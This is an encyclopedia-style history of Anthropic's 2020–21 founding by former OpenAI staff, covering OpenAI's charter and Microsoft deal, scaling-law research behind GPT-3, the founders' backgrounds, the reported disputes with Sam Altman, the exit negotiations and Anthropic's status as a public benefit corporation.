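# The founding of Anthropic: the 2020–21 departures from OpenAI, the founding team and the first investors

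## OpenAI before the split, and the people who left

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for its Claude language models. A group of former employees of OpenAI, another San Francisco laboratory, founded it in January 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research until December 2020, and his sister Daniela Amodei became its president. In May 2021 the company announced its first large sale of shares to outside investors, a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The people involved still disagree about why the group left, but there is much less dispute about what its members had built at OpenAI. That work explains why a new AI company needed so much money so early.

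### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In a signed launch statement, two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and argued that this freedom would help its staff concentrate on doing good. Conn (2015) reprinted the statement in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

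In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". More loosely, the term means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that.

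That last idea led to an unusual promise, now known as the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the late stages of development. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The clause leaves much undefined, including who decides whether a rival is value-aligned. Although OpenAI's staff were supposed to be ready to give up the lead, the charter also committed them to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, arguing that advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough.

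Staying at the cutting edge cost more than OpenAI had planned for. In its March 2019 announcement, *OpenAI LP*, it said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the coming years, and that no existing legal form suited it. So it set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the charter came before their own financial stake. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing.

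The company then employed around 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy. People from all three areas later left together. OpenAI said that for the time being it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products".

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. The two companies would develop supercomputing technology together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

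### Why the models needed so much money

OpenAI put more and more of its computing power into large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of a text. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI held back the full version until November because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text.

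How much better would a bigger model be? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out to measure this at OpenAI. They trained models of the same general type as GPT-2, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. When data is plentiful, they found, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N in a very simple way:

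L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so a model twice as large has a loss about 5% lower. The pattern held across six orders of magnitude in model size. It hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

Scaling is expensive because doubling a model's size reduces the loss by only about 5%. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model roughly 9,000 times as large. The exponent for computing power is lower still, about 0.05, so ten times the computing reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve has to flatten somewhere, but they saw no sign of it at the sizes they tested.

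In return, a laboratory could read off a curve roughly how much better a model would become before paying to train it, whereas most research ideas may or may not work. A laboratory that could not raise the money would tend to fall behind one that could, however good its researchers were. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a growing budget. With ten times the computing power, they recommended making the model about five times larger and using a little less than twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind researchers revised it in 2022 in favour of more data, but this did not make training any cheaper.

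GPT-3 was where OpenAI put the idea to the test. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of anything in the scaling study. Training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days, against tens for GPT-2. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.)

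For each new task, they put a few worked examples in front of a question and let GPT-3 continue the pattern, without retraining it. They called this few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure matched the best results from systems that other researchers had trained specifically for such questions and that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 did less well on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

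According to the paper, a bug had left some of the test material in the training data. The team found it too late and could not afford to train the model again, so they dropped several of the affected tests from the paper.

In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private test that let selected customers use GPT-3 through an online interface. Fifteen months earlier, it had said that it was not working on commercial products.

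Some of the same people were also working on learning from human feedback. A model that predicts text well is not necessarily helpful or truthful, and it is hard to write a formula for either quality. So the researchers show people two outputs and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. Paul Christiano was the study's first author, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown. By 2020 OpenAI had applied the method to language models that summarise texts.

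### The founding team

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round in May 2021 and listed its team's earlier research: GPT-3, scaling laws, learning from human preferences, two projects on the inner workings of neural networks, and two older papers discussed below. The announcement gave job titles for only two people, Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. The others continued in the fields they had worked in at OpenAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists grander titles for them, but those are their titles as of October 2026.

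Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI. He studied physics at Princeton and then switched to biology, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), and he came to AI through jobs at Baidu and Google. While at Google in 2016, he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical ways a learning system could go wrong, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. He joined OpenAI the same year. In 2018 he and a colleague, Danny Hernandez, published *AI and Compute*, which showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. In the GPT-3 paper's statement of contributions, Brown and colleagues write that he "designed and led the research".

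Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI from the payments company Stripe in 2018. She was a manager, not a researcher, and is not an author of the GPT-3 paper. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, says she was vice president of safety and policy, though it is not the best source for this. If that is right, her title covered two of the three areas into which OpenAI divided its staff.

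Jack Clark, a former technology journalist at Bloomberg, was OpenAI's policy director. He explained to the press why OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 slowly. For GPT-3, he led the analysis of ethical impacts, which meant examining the model for bias and testing whether readers could tell its news articles from human ones, which they found difficult. His first job at Anthropic was also in policy, and by 2026 he was running the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house think tank.

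Chris Olah worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while at Google. At OpenAI he led a small team on a project called Circuits, which studied image-recognition networks neuron by neuron. For example, the team found neurons that respond to curves and traced how later layers combine them into detectors for more complicated shapes. A follow-up, *Multimodal Neurons*, described neurons that respond to the same subject whether it appears in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Olah had no part in GPT-3. He started interpretability research at Anthropic and was still leading it in 2026.

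Tom Brown is listed first on the GPT-3 paper, although he shares the lead credit equally with Ben Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. An engineer, he helped write the software that spread GPT-3's training over a very large number of chips, and he had done similar work for the scaling study. At Anthropic he started out engineering large training runs again, and later became chief compute officer.

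Jared Kaplan was a professor of theoretical physics at Johns Hopkins University, and both the scaling paper and the GPT-3 paper list him under Johns Hopkins and OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, another physicist, was on OpenAI's research staff. The two led the scaling study together. The GPT-3 paper credits them with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to decide how large the model and its dataset should be. Both men went to Anthropic as researchers. By 2026 Kaplan was chief science officer and McCandlish was chief architect.

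The GPT-3 paper credits Ben Mann, also on the technical staff, with helping to build the models, running training experiments, preparing the training data with Alec Radford, working on the test tasks and writing part of the procedure that feeds text to the model. He joined Anthropic as an engineer at its founding, and in 2026 he was one of the two heads of Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm.

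Only eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, about a quarter, had joined Anthropic by the end of its first year. Six are in the group above: Brown, Mann, Kaplan, Clark, McCandlish and Dario Amodei. The other two, Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan, joined during that year.

The departures look larger in the credits for particular jobs. Three of the four people who ran the pre-training experiments left, as did the person who designed the research, both people who had predicted that it would work, and the head of the impact analysis. For the scaling paper, the head count is high too, since five of its ten authors went to Anthropic. These credits are good evidence because the team wrote them in the first half of 2020, before anyone had a founding story to tell, although several of the future founders helped to write the paper.

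OpenAI kept the trained GPT-3 model, its contract with Microsoft and important technical staff. Radford, who first showed that language models could learn from a few examples, stayed until 2024, as did Sutskever, an early champion of scaling. None of Anthropic's founders was credited with tuning OpenAI's computing clusters or writing its fast chip-level code. The founders knew how to build a model like GPT-3, but they didn't have the computing infrastructure to do it.

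### How many founders?

The number of founders depends on the source and its purpose. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator so it could sell shares to the public. The cover of this prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei and "our five other co-founders". Lichtenberg lists the five as Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah.

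Longer lists of the founders include Mann as the eighth. In *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, Dina (2026) found the explanation for his omission in a footnote on page 248 of an Anthropic document. Anthropic writes there that Mann has been with the company since its founding in January 2021 and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but that the term does not include him elsewhere in the document because he does not belong to the company through which the other seven jointly cast a controlling vote. This reason concerns voting rights in 2026 and has no bearing on what anyone did in 2021.

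Anthropic has not been consistent about whether Mann is a co-founder. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders at an event in 2024, and a company video that December featured seven. But less than two weeks before it filed the prospectus, Anthropic called Mann a co-founder in an announcement about its Singapore office. When the *San Francisco Standard* asked about this, a spokesperson said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". The prospectus lists seven co-founders, but eight people from OpenAI arguably have a reasonable claim to the title. Here "the co-founders" means the seven, and Mann is mentioned by name.

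Press reports from 2021 give higher figures, of eleven or more, because they count everyone who moved from OpenAI to the new company. The early arrivals included Askell, a philosopher who had worked on policy; Henighan, a researcher on both the scaling study and GPT-3; and Danny Hernandez and Nicholas Joseph, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Together with the eight, they make twelve, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's staff, which had numbered about 100 in March 2019 and had grown since.

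Not everybody who left OpenAI that winter went to Anthropic. Christiano, who ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, resigned in January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for more theoretical work on the same problem. He was neither a founder nor an early employee of Anthropic, though people sometimes put him in the group because he had co-authored papers with several of the founders and, years later, served for a while as a trustee of the body that helps choose the company's board.

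## Why they left: the disputes inside OpenAI and the competing explanations

Most of the detail about these disputes came out in 2026, more than five years after the split. In March, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* published an account based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. The Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* also had internal documents, including notes that Dario Amodei kept at OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their article at length. In September, Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, published an article in *The Atlantic*. Two Chinese pieces summarize its main findings: 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

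Many of these reporters' sources work or used to work for OpenAI or Anthropic, and some spoke anonymously, so it matters who gave each account.

### Raising money from governments

Early in 2016, before they were colleagues, Amodei and Greg Brockman argued about AI and government in the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that seeks the ways to do the most good and that took up the risks of advanced AI early. Brockman thought that the makers of AI should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei thought that on sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was developing, it would be better to tell the government first. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman later saw this exchange as an example of the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

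Amodei joined OpenAI a few months later. By the autumn of 2017 OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk, its main funder, was pulling back. Amodei had hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the nonprofit could coordinate the AI companies and eventually help bring about an international agreement on advanced AI. Brockman took from this the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China, since leaving some of them out might destabilise the world. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about resigning.

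Staff came to call the idea the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In other words, every government might prefer that nobody paid, but none could risk being the only one that hadn't. According to Roose, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI out of private hands for national security reasons, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and spend the money on building it. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to them and other executives that the plan would speed up an arms race, could lead to human rights abuses, and would make OpenAI lose its moral legitimacy.

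OpenAI denies most of this. It told Roose that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reported that OpenAI told *The New Yorker* the description of a bidding war was "ridiculous" and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about cooperation between nations. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz recalled another defence, that the company had talked about giving AGI to governments, not selling it.

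This dispute is partly about wording. A government that funds a laboratory in return for early use of its AGI has bought something, whatever the deal is called. The claim that nobody took the idea seriously is harder to accept, because Farrow and Marantz, who had documents from the time, report that executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor.

It is also unclear why OpenAI dropped the plan. Farrow and Marantz write that it did so after several employees talked about quitting. Both summaries of Roose's article link the end of the plan to Microsoft's investment, which came about a year and a half after Amodei's email.

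### Who would be in charge

Another of Amodei's grievances was the firings of 2017, which he thought needlessly cruel. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and their contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic.

Musk left early in 2018, and Sam Altman, another OpenAI founder, stepped in to lead it. Hagey and Jin report that Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei would stay only if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised him they would not be. Later, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

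All three men confirmed to Farrow and Marantz that this second arrangement existed, which makes it the least disputed of these episodes, but accounts of what it was differ. Farrow and Marantz describe a secret bargain in which Altman became chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two wanted him to. Altman says he took the job only because people asked him to. Brockman says the arrangement was informal and that he and Sutskever had objected to it.

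Strictly speaking, Altman could keep both promises, because Brockman and Sutskever could have the power to fire him without running OpenAI themselves. But Altman had promised to take power away from them, as Amodei wanted, and Amodei now learned that they could fire Altman.

The next fight began when Brockman wanted to work on OpenAI's GPT models, for which Alec Radford had laid the groundwork. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off the project, and Altman lobbied Amodei on Brockman's behalf. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman that he could not join. When Altman asked her to find a way to include him, she offered to step down as head of the project, but Altman asked her to stay.

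Dario Amodei then told a staff meeting his reasons for excluding Brockman. One was that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. This mortified Radford, who felt that the executives were using his preferences in their own fight. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. Hagey and Jin include no reply from Brockman, and nothing in their description of the quarrel concerns model safety.

They also describe smaller complaints about credit. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed when Brockman, who had contributed less to OpenAI's charter than he had, discussed it on a podcast. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in 2019, Altman wrote to the board that Amodei would report directly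 to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

### The Microsoft deal

The dispute most closely tied to OpenAI's stated mission came in the spring of 2019, during the talks over Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the charter's merge-and-assist clause. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman agreed. In June, with the deal almost closed, Amodei found a provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger.

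Amodei later said that this one provision had betrayed 80% of the charter. When he raised it with Altman, Altman told him that the contract contained nothing of the kind. So Amodei read the passage out to him, and then got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

Roose's version differs slightly. As 龙 summarises it, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft would not accept his terms, and Amodei believed that Altman had either given in to close the deal or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it. 量子位 writes that Altman first agreed to deal with the demand, failed to get it into the contract, and let Amodei think he had discussed it with Microsoft. These could be different moments in the same negotiation. In every version, what Altman told Amodei did not match the contract or what had happened in the talks, and that claim always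 comes from Amodei's side.

The provision mattered because it let one investor veto a merger, and only three months earlier OpenAI had said publicly that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. But Amodei's figure of 80% looks too high, because the same clause of OpenAI's public commitment also commits it to stop competing with such an organisation and start assisting it, and it could do both without a merger.

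Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei and sat on OpenAI's board, separately objected that the new capped-profit company undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz cite notes from the time that record him voting against the change, but they report that the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI provided the minutes and says several employees remember him abstaining.

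### Reviews, accusations and customers

Altman wrote to the board about Amodei's promotion in November 2019, and the truce lasted only a few months. Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting against him and urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard this from another senior executive, so Daniela brought the executive into the room, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. Hagey and Jin's account of the scene is much the same as Farrow and Marantz's, although they may have relied on some of the same people. Altman told *The New Yorker* that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

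By March 2020 relations were bad enough that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one of Daniela, who had headed engineering teams at OpenAI and, for a while, its people department (Steven Levy, WIRED, 2025). He accused her of creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way. He had first shown the review to Altman, who thought it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw it.

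The quarrel over customers began when OpenAI let selected outsiders try GPT-3. Amodei asked Altman which customers had approval, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned. 量子位 adds that Amodei suspected management of bypassing the review process to sell the model faster. The same year, Altman met the rapper Kanye West and offered to let him test GPT-3. West had recently posted a video in which he seemed to urinate on a Grammy award, and Clark blocked the idea.

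The story about the longer list is the more serious of the two, because OpenAI could not guarantee that GPT-3 would refuse harmful requests, and controlling who had access was one of its few safeguards. But a second list might have an innocent explanation, such as a later update, and neither Chinese summary includes an answer from Altman about it.

### Safety, trust or power

Anthropic's founders have usually said they left because they were concerned about safety, and some of the evidence for this dates from before they left. Amodei's 2017 email and his demands over the Microsoft contract were both about what OpenAI would do with AGI. In 2019, according to 量子位, he wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it. One of his last conditions for staying was that the safety team be able to stop a product release.

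But safety cannot fully explain why they left. It has no obvious connection to the Obama slides, Daniela's review or equal publicity. Amodei was also not trying to hold back the technology itself. His team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI's first commercial product was access to GPT-3.

Distrust of Altman explains more of these events. In Amodei's telling, Altman said one thing to him and something else turned out to be true in all four cases: the promises about Brockman and Sutskever, the merger provision, the accusation of plotting and the customer lists. He concluded in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The notes are good evidence of what Amodei believed but weaker evidence that he was right, since he was a party to every dispute.

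Sutskever's later behaviour lends some support to Amodei's view of Altman. By 2023 Sutskever too had come to distrust Altman, and he compiled about seventy pages of internal messages and other material for OpenAI's board. He and Amodei were never close, and Amodei had tried to keep him from running the company. Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in either man's papers, only a long list of smaller incidents. Amodei's objections to Brockman were different, and seem to have concerned ambition and recklessness more than dishonesty.

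Some of the Amodeis' former colleagues attribute the break to a power struggle. One told Roose that Dario often announced that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right, which made it hard to disagree and irritated people outside the safety teams. Managers suspected that he was using safety to gain control over decisions. The quarrels over the language project and over credit fit this explanation best, as does Dario's response when Altman asked him to stay. He insisted on reporting directly to the board and said that he could not work with Brockman.

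The Decoder finds plenty of support in Hagey's reporting for the founders' version, but also personal slights and a constant feeling of being overlooked. That account seems about right for Dario Amodei, but it is less convincing for the people who went with him. Nearly a dozen other employees left, and most of them were not competing with Brockman. Personal loyalty may have played a part, since the Amodeis' circle at OpenAI was close enough to have a nickname, "the pandas". But Clark had seen the countries plan and the offer to West for himself.

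Power and safety are also difficult to separate when the people involved expect to build AGI. Anyone who thinks the technology could be catastrophic in the wrong hands will treat an argument about an organisation chart as an argument about safety. Marantz similarly said on the radio that the rivalry is often petty, but the people in it believe the stakes are existential. Amodei may have sincerely believed that OpenAI would be safer if he had more control over it, and that belief would have looked like ambition to everybody else.

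### What the founders have said since

Amodei was slow to blame anyone by name in public. In September 2023, Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* reported that he had left to build a more trusted model. He described a group inside OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that scale alone would not give them the right values. When he mentioned trust, he meant the group members' trust in each other.

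He went further in a November 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying it was false that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal, although there had been a lot of discussion about how to do it. He also denied that they had left over commercialisation, pointing out that they had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in selling it. He cared about how a company went about these things, and whether safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He argued that there was no point in fighting over somebody else's vision when you could leave with people you trusted and pursue your own.

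This is hard to reconcile with 龙's summary of Roose, in which Amodei resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI as a betrayal of its founding promise. He also remembered the merger provision as a betrayal of most of the charter, which doesn't fit easily with his remarks to Fridman. He may have accepted the investment while objecting to one of its terms, but in 2024 he described the dispute in much milder terms than in his notes.

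By early 2026 he was less careful, at least inside Anthropic. After OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic, he wrote to staff that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". According to Hagey and Jin, he also compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. A few months later both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

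His public explanation moved from a difference of vision towards a judgment of Altman's character, though his private view changed much less, since the notes from his OpenAI years already contain that judgment. He may have held back in public in the meantime partly because both sides had promised in the exit agreement not to disparage each other. Throughout, he has held that powerful models are coming and that a laboratory worried about them should build them itself.

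### How far apart were they?

Amodei explained his disagreement with OpenAI in a long memo during his last weeks there in late 2020. As Hagey and Jin describe it, he distinguished two types of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI will bring. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

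Hagey and Jin do not explain what the percentages measure, which could be staff, spending or something vaguer. But the memo supports what Amodei told Fridman about commercialisation, and he wrote it before he had his own company to defend. He accepted some commercial work but wanted less of it. OpenAI, with its capped profits, also combined commercial and public aims, so the two sides disagreed about the proportions and about who would be trusted to keep to them.

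In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, Karen Hao writes that Amodei played a large part in scaling up the GPT models and argues that Anthropic went on to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance. In her account, both companies chased scale and were secretive, and Anthropic began as a rival despite its talk of cooperation. She thinks the split did little to change the direction of the industry. She is plainly right about scale, since the people who left had worked out the case for larger models and intended to keep building them.

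The best answer to Hao is that the founders did not claim to disagree with OpenAI about scale. Two laboratories can train the same kind of model and still differ over who may use it, who can delay its release, and whether an investor can veto a promise to stop competing. Amodei fought Altman over all three before leaving, which somewhat weakened Amodei's own position. Anthropic's later behaviour can't settle what its founders wanted in 2020 either, because a company can start with different intentions and then face the same competitors and the same bills. But a company that meant to build frontier models could not avoid those pressures, and if they were strong enough to change OpenAI, better intentions would not protect Anthropic from them for long.

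## How the group left and set up a new company

In 2019 Dario Amodei considered leaving OpenAI for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, Jared Kaplan, who was running the scaling research with Sam McCandlish, asked why they shouldn't instead take everyone who cared about safety and start a company. They did so in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out.

Nearly all the detail about how the group left and set up the company comes from two reports. Roose is the only source for Kaplan's suggestion, the group's private planning channel, the demand for a safety veto, the exit terms and the dramatic end of the last staff meeting. Hagey and Jin are the only source for Altman's visit to Amodei's house, two further demands and Daniela Amodei's part in the talks. Both reports mention lawyers, and they don't contradict each other, but neither confirms much of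 the other.

### Bargaining with Altman

During 2020 the future founders opened a private Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. According to 量子位, the seven used the channel to discuss which researchers to take with them, where to raise money, how many graphics processors (the chips used to train AI models) they would need, and what to call the company.

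Meanwhile, Amodei was telling Altman his conditions for staying. Roose reports that Amodei wanted his safety team to have the power to stop a new product. Hagey and Jin write that when Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Altman could hardly have agreed to all of this. A veto would have let Amodei's team overrule him on what OpenAI sold, a few months after the company had launched its first commercial product. Reporting to the board would have made Amodei Altman's equal. Amodei would also still have answered to the two men he distrusted, because Altman and Brockman both sat on the board.

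According to Roose, Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped that asking for it would force a compromise. It is therefore hard to say how much he still wanted to stay. He had little to lose by asking for too much, because a new company was already half planned in a private channel. But he had just been arguing with Altman over which customers could use GPT-3, and a veto would have settled such arguments, so the request was probably more than a pretext.

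Once it was clear that Altman would not give way, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations, which the group called "the divorce". According to Roose, the settlement gave those leaving a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff and barred them from poaching anyone for a year after that. It also let them take some internal research documents. Both sides agreed not to disparage each other in public.

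OpenAI had little leverage to demand terms less generous to the people leaving. California law voids most agreements not to compete, so OpenAI could not forbid its employees to found or join a rival, though it could control its documents and code. In return for allowing a short period of recruiting, it got a year of relative stability among the staff who remained. The documents may have been the bigger concession, since a record of which experiments failed can save a new laboratory a lot of money.

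Departure dates offer some independent support for the recruiting window. In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, readers used Twitter and LinkedIn to try to work out who else had gone. Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. The readers were not looking for a pattern, but these dates are roughly what one would expect if the group had a few weeks to make offers. Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen people who left with the Amodeis within weeks. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, counts 14 researchers, including Daniela, who eventually followed Dario.

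### The last staff meeting

OpenAI staff learned of the departures at a video meeting in December 2020. Altman opened it as usual with news about research, then handed over to Amodei, who calmly told everyone that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an organisation focused on AI safety. Staff filled the chat with shocked emoji and exclamation marks. People wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager was. Jack Clark typed "I love you all", and then the seven leaders' screens went black as OpenAI removed them from the call. The company also cut off their email and Slack and locked their laptops remotely.

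This account may make the lockout seem more dramatic than it was. Many companies cut off departing staff at once, especially those joining a competitor. OpenAI already knew exactly who was leaving and on what terms, so it had probably planned the lockout before Amodei began to speak.

A few hours later the seven held their first meeting as a company, also by video. They had no work computers, no chips and no data. According to 龙, they drank a toast and laughed more than they had in months.

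### What OpenAI told the public

On 29 December OpenAI (2020) announced in a short notice, *Organizational update*, that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI credited him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom OpenAI did not name, were planning a new project, which they had told OpenAI would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished Amodei "and his co-founders" well and said he looked forward to collaborating with them for years.

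OpenAI also quoted Amodei's remarks to the staff. He thanked Altman and said that he was proud of their work and that, because everyone shared the goal of safe AGI, it was "incumbent on all of us in this space to work together".

The notice is consistent with Roose's account, which also describes Amodei as calm. But nothing in it suggests that the two sides had fought over a veto or had been negotiating through lawyers. If Roose is right about the non-disparagement agreement, neither side was free to criticize the other, so the notice's warm tone is poor evidence of how they felt. The remark about research and products is more useful because it agrees with the memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI, in which he wanted a company to put public good well ahead of the market.

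Mira Murati, who had led the launch of GPT-3 to customers, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and OpenAI named no new vice president of research. Altman called safety "a key part of Mira's new role". The stated purpose was to integrate research, product and safety. Amodei had asked for a safety team that could stop a product, but OpenAI gave one executive responsibility for both safety and products. Murati argued that OpenAI would gain experience of deploying models safely by carefully putting them into everyday products.

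Outsiders worried about OpenAI after the departures. One LessWrong reader wrote that losing Amodei, Chris Olah and Clark made it more likely that OpenAI was increasing the risk from AI. When Paul Christiano left too, another asked what alignment research OpenAI still had. Somebody pointed out that Jan Leike, who later moved to Anthropic in 2024, had just joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team.

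### The legal form

The founders incorporated Anthropic in January 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duty to the company and its stockholders. According to Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. By 2026 Anthropic's named benefit was "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

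The duty to "balance" is loose, because Delaware law does not rank the three interests or fix how much profit a company should give up for the others. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, even if the company harms other people, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. The company must report to its stockholders every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but it need not publish the report. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of the votes has been enough to turn a public benefit corporation back into a normal company.

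If Anthropic's directors delay a model for safety reasons and the company loses money, its legal form helps them defend that choice against angry investors, but it does not require them to delay anything. Daniela Amodei has said that people who care only about their return may be the wrong investors for the company.

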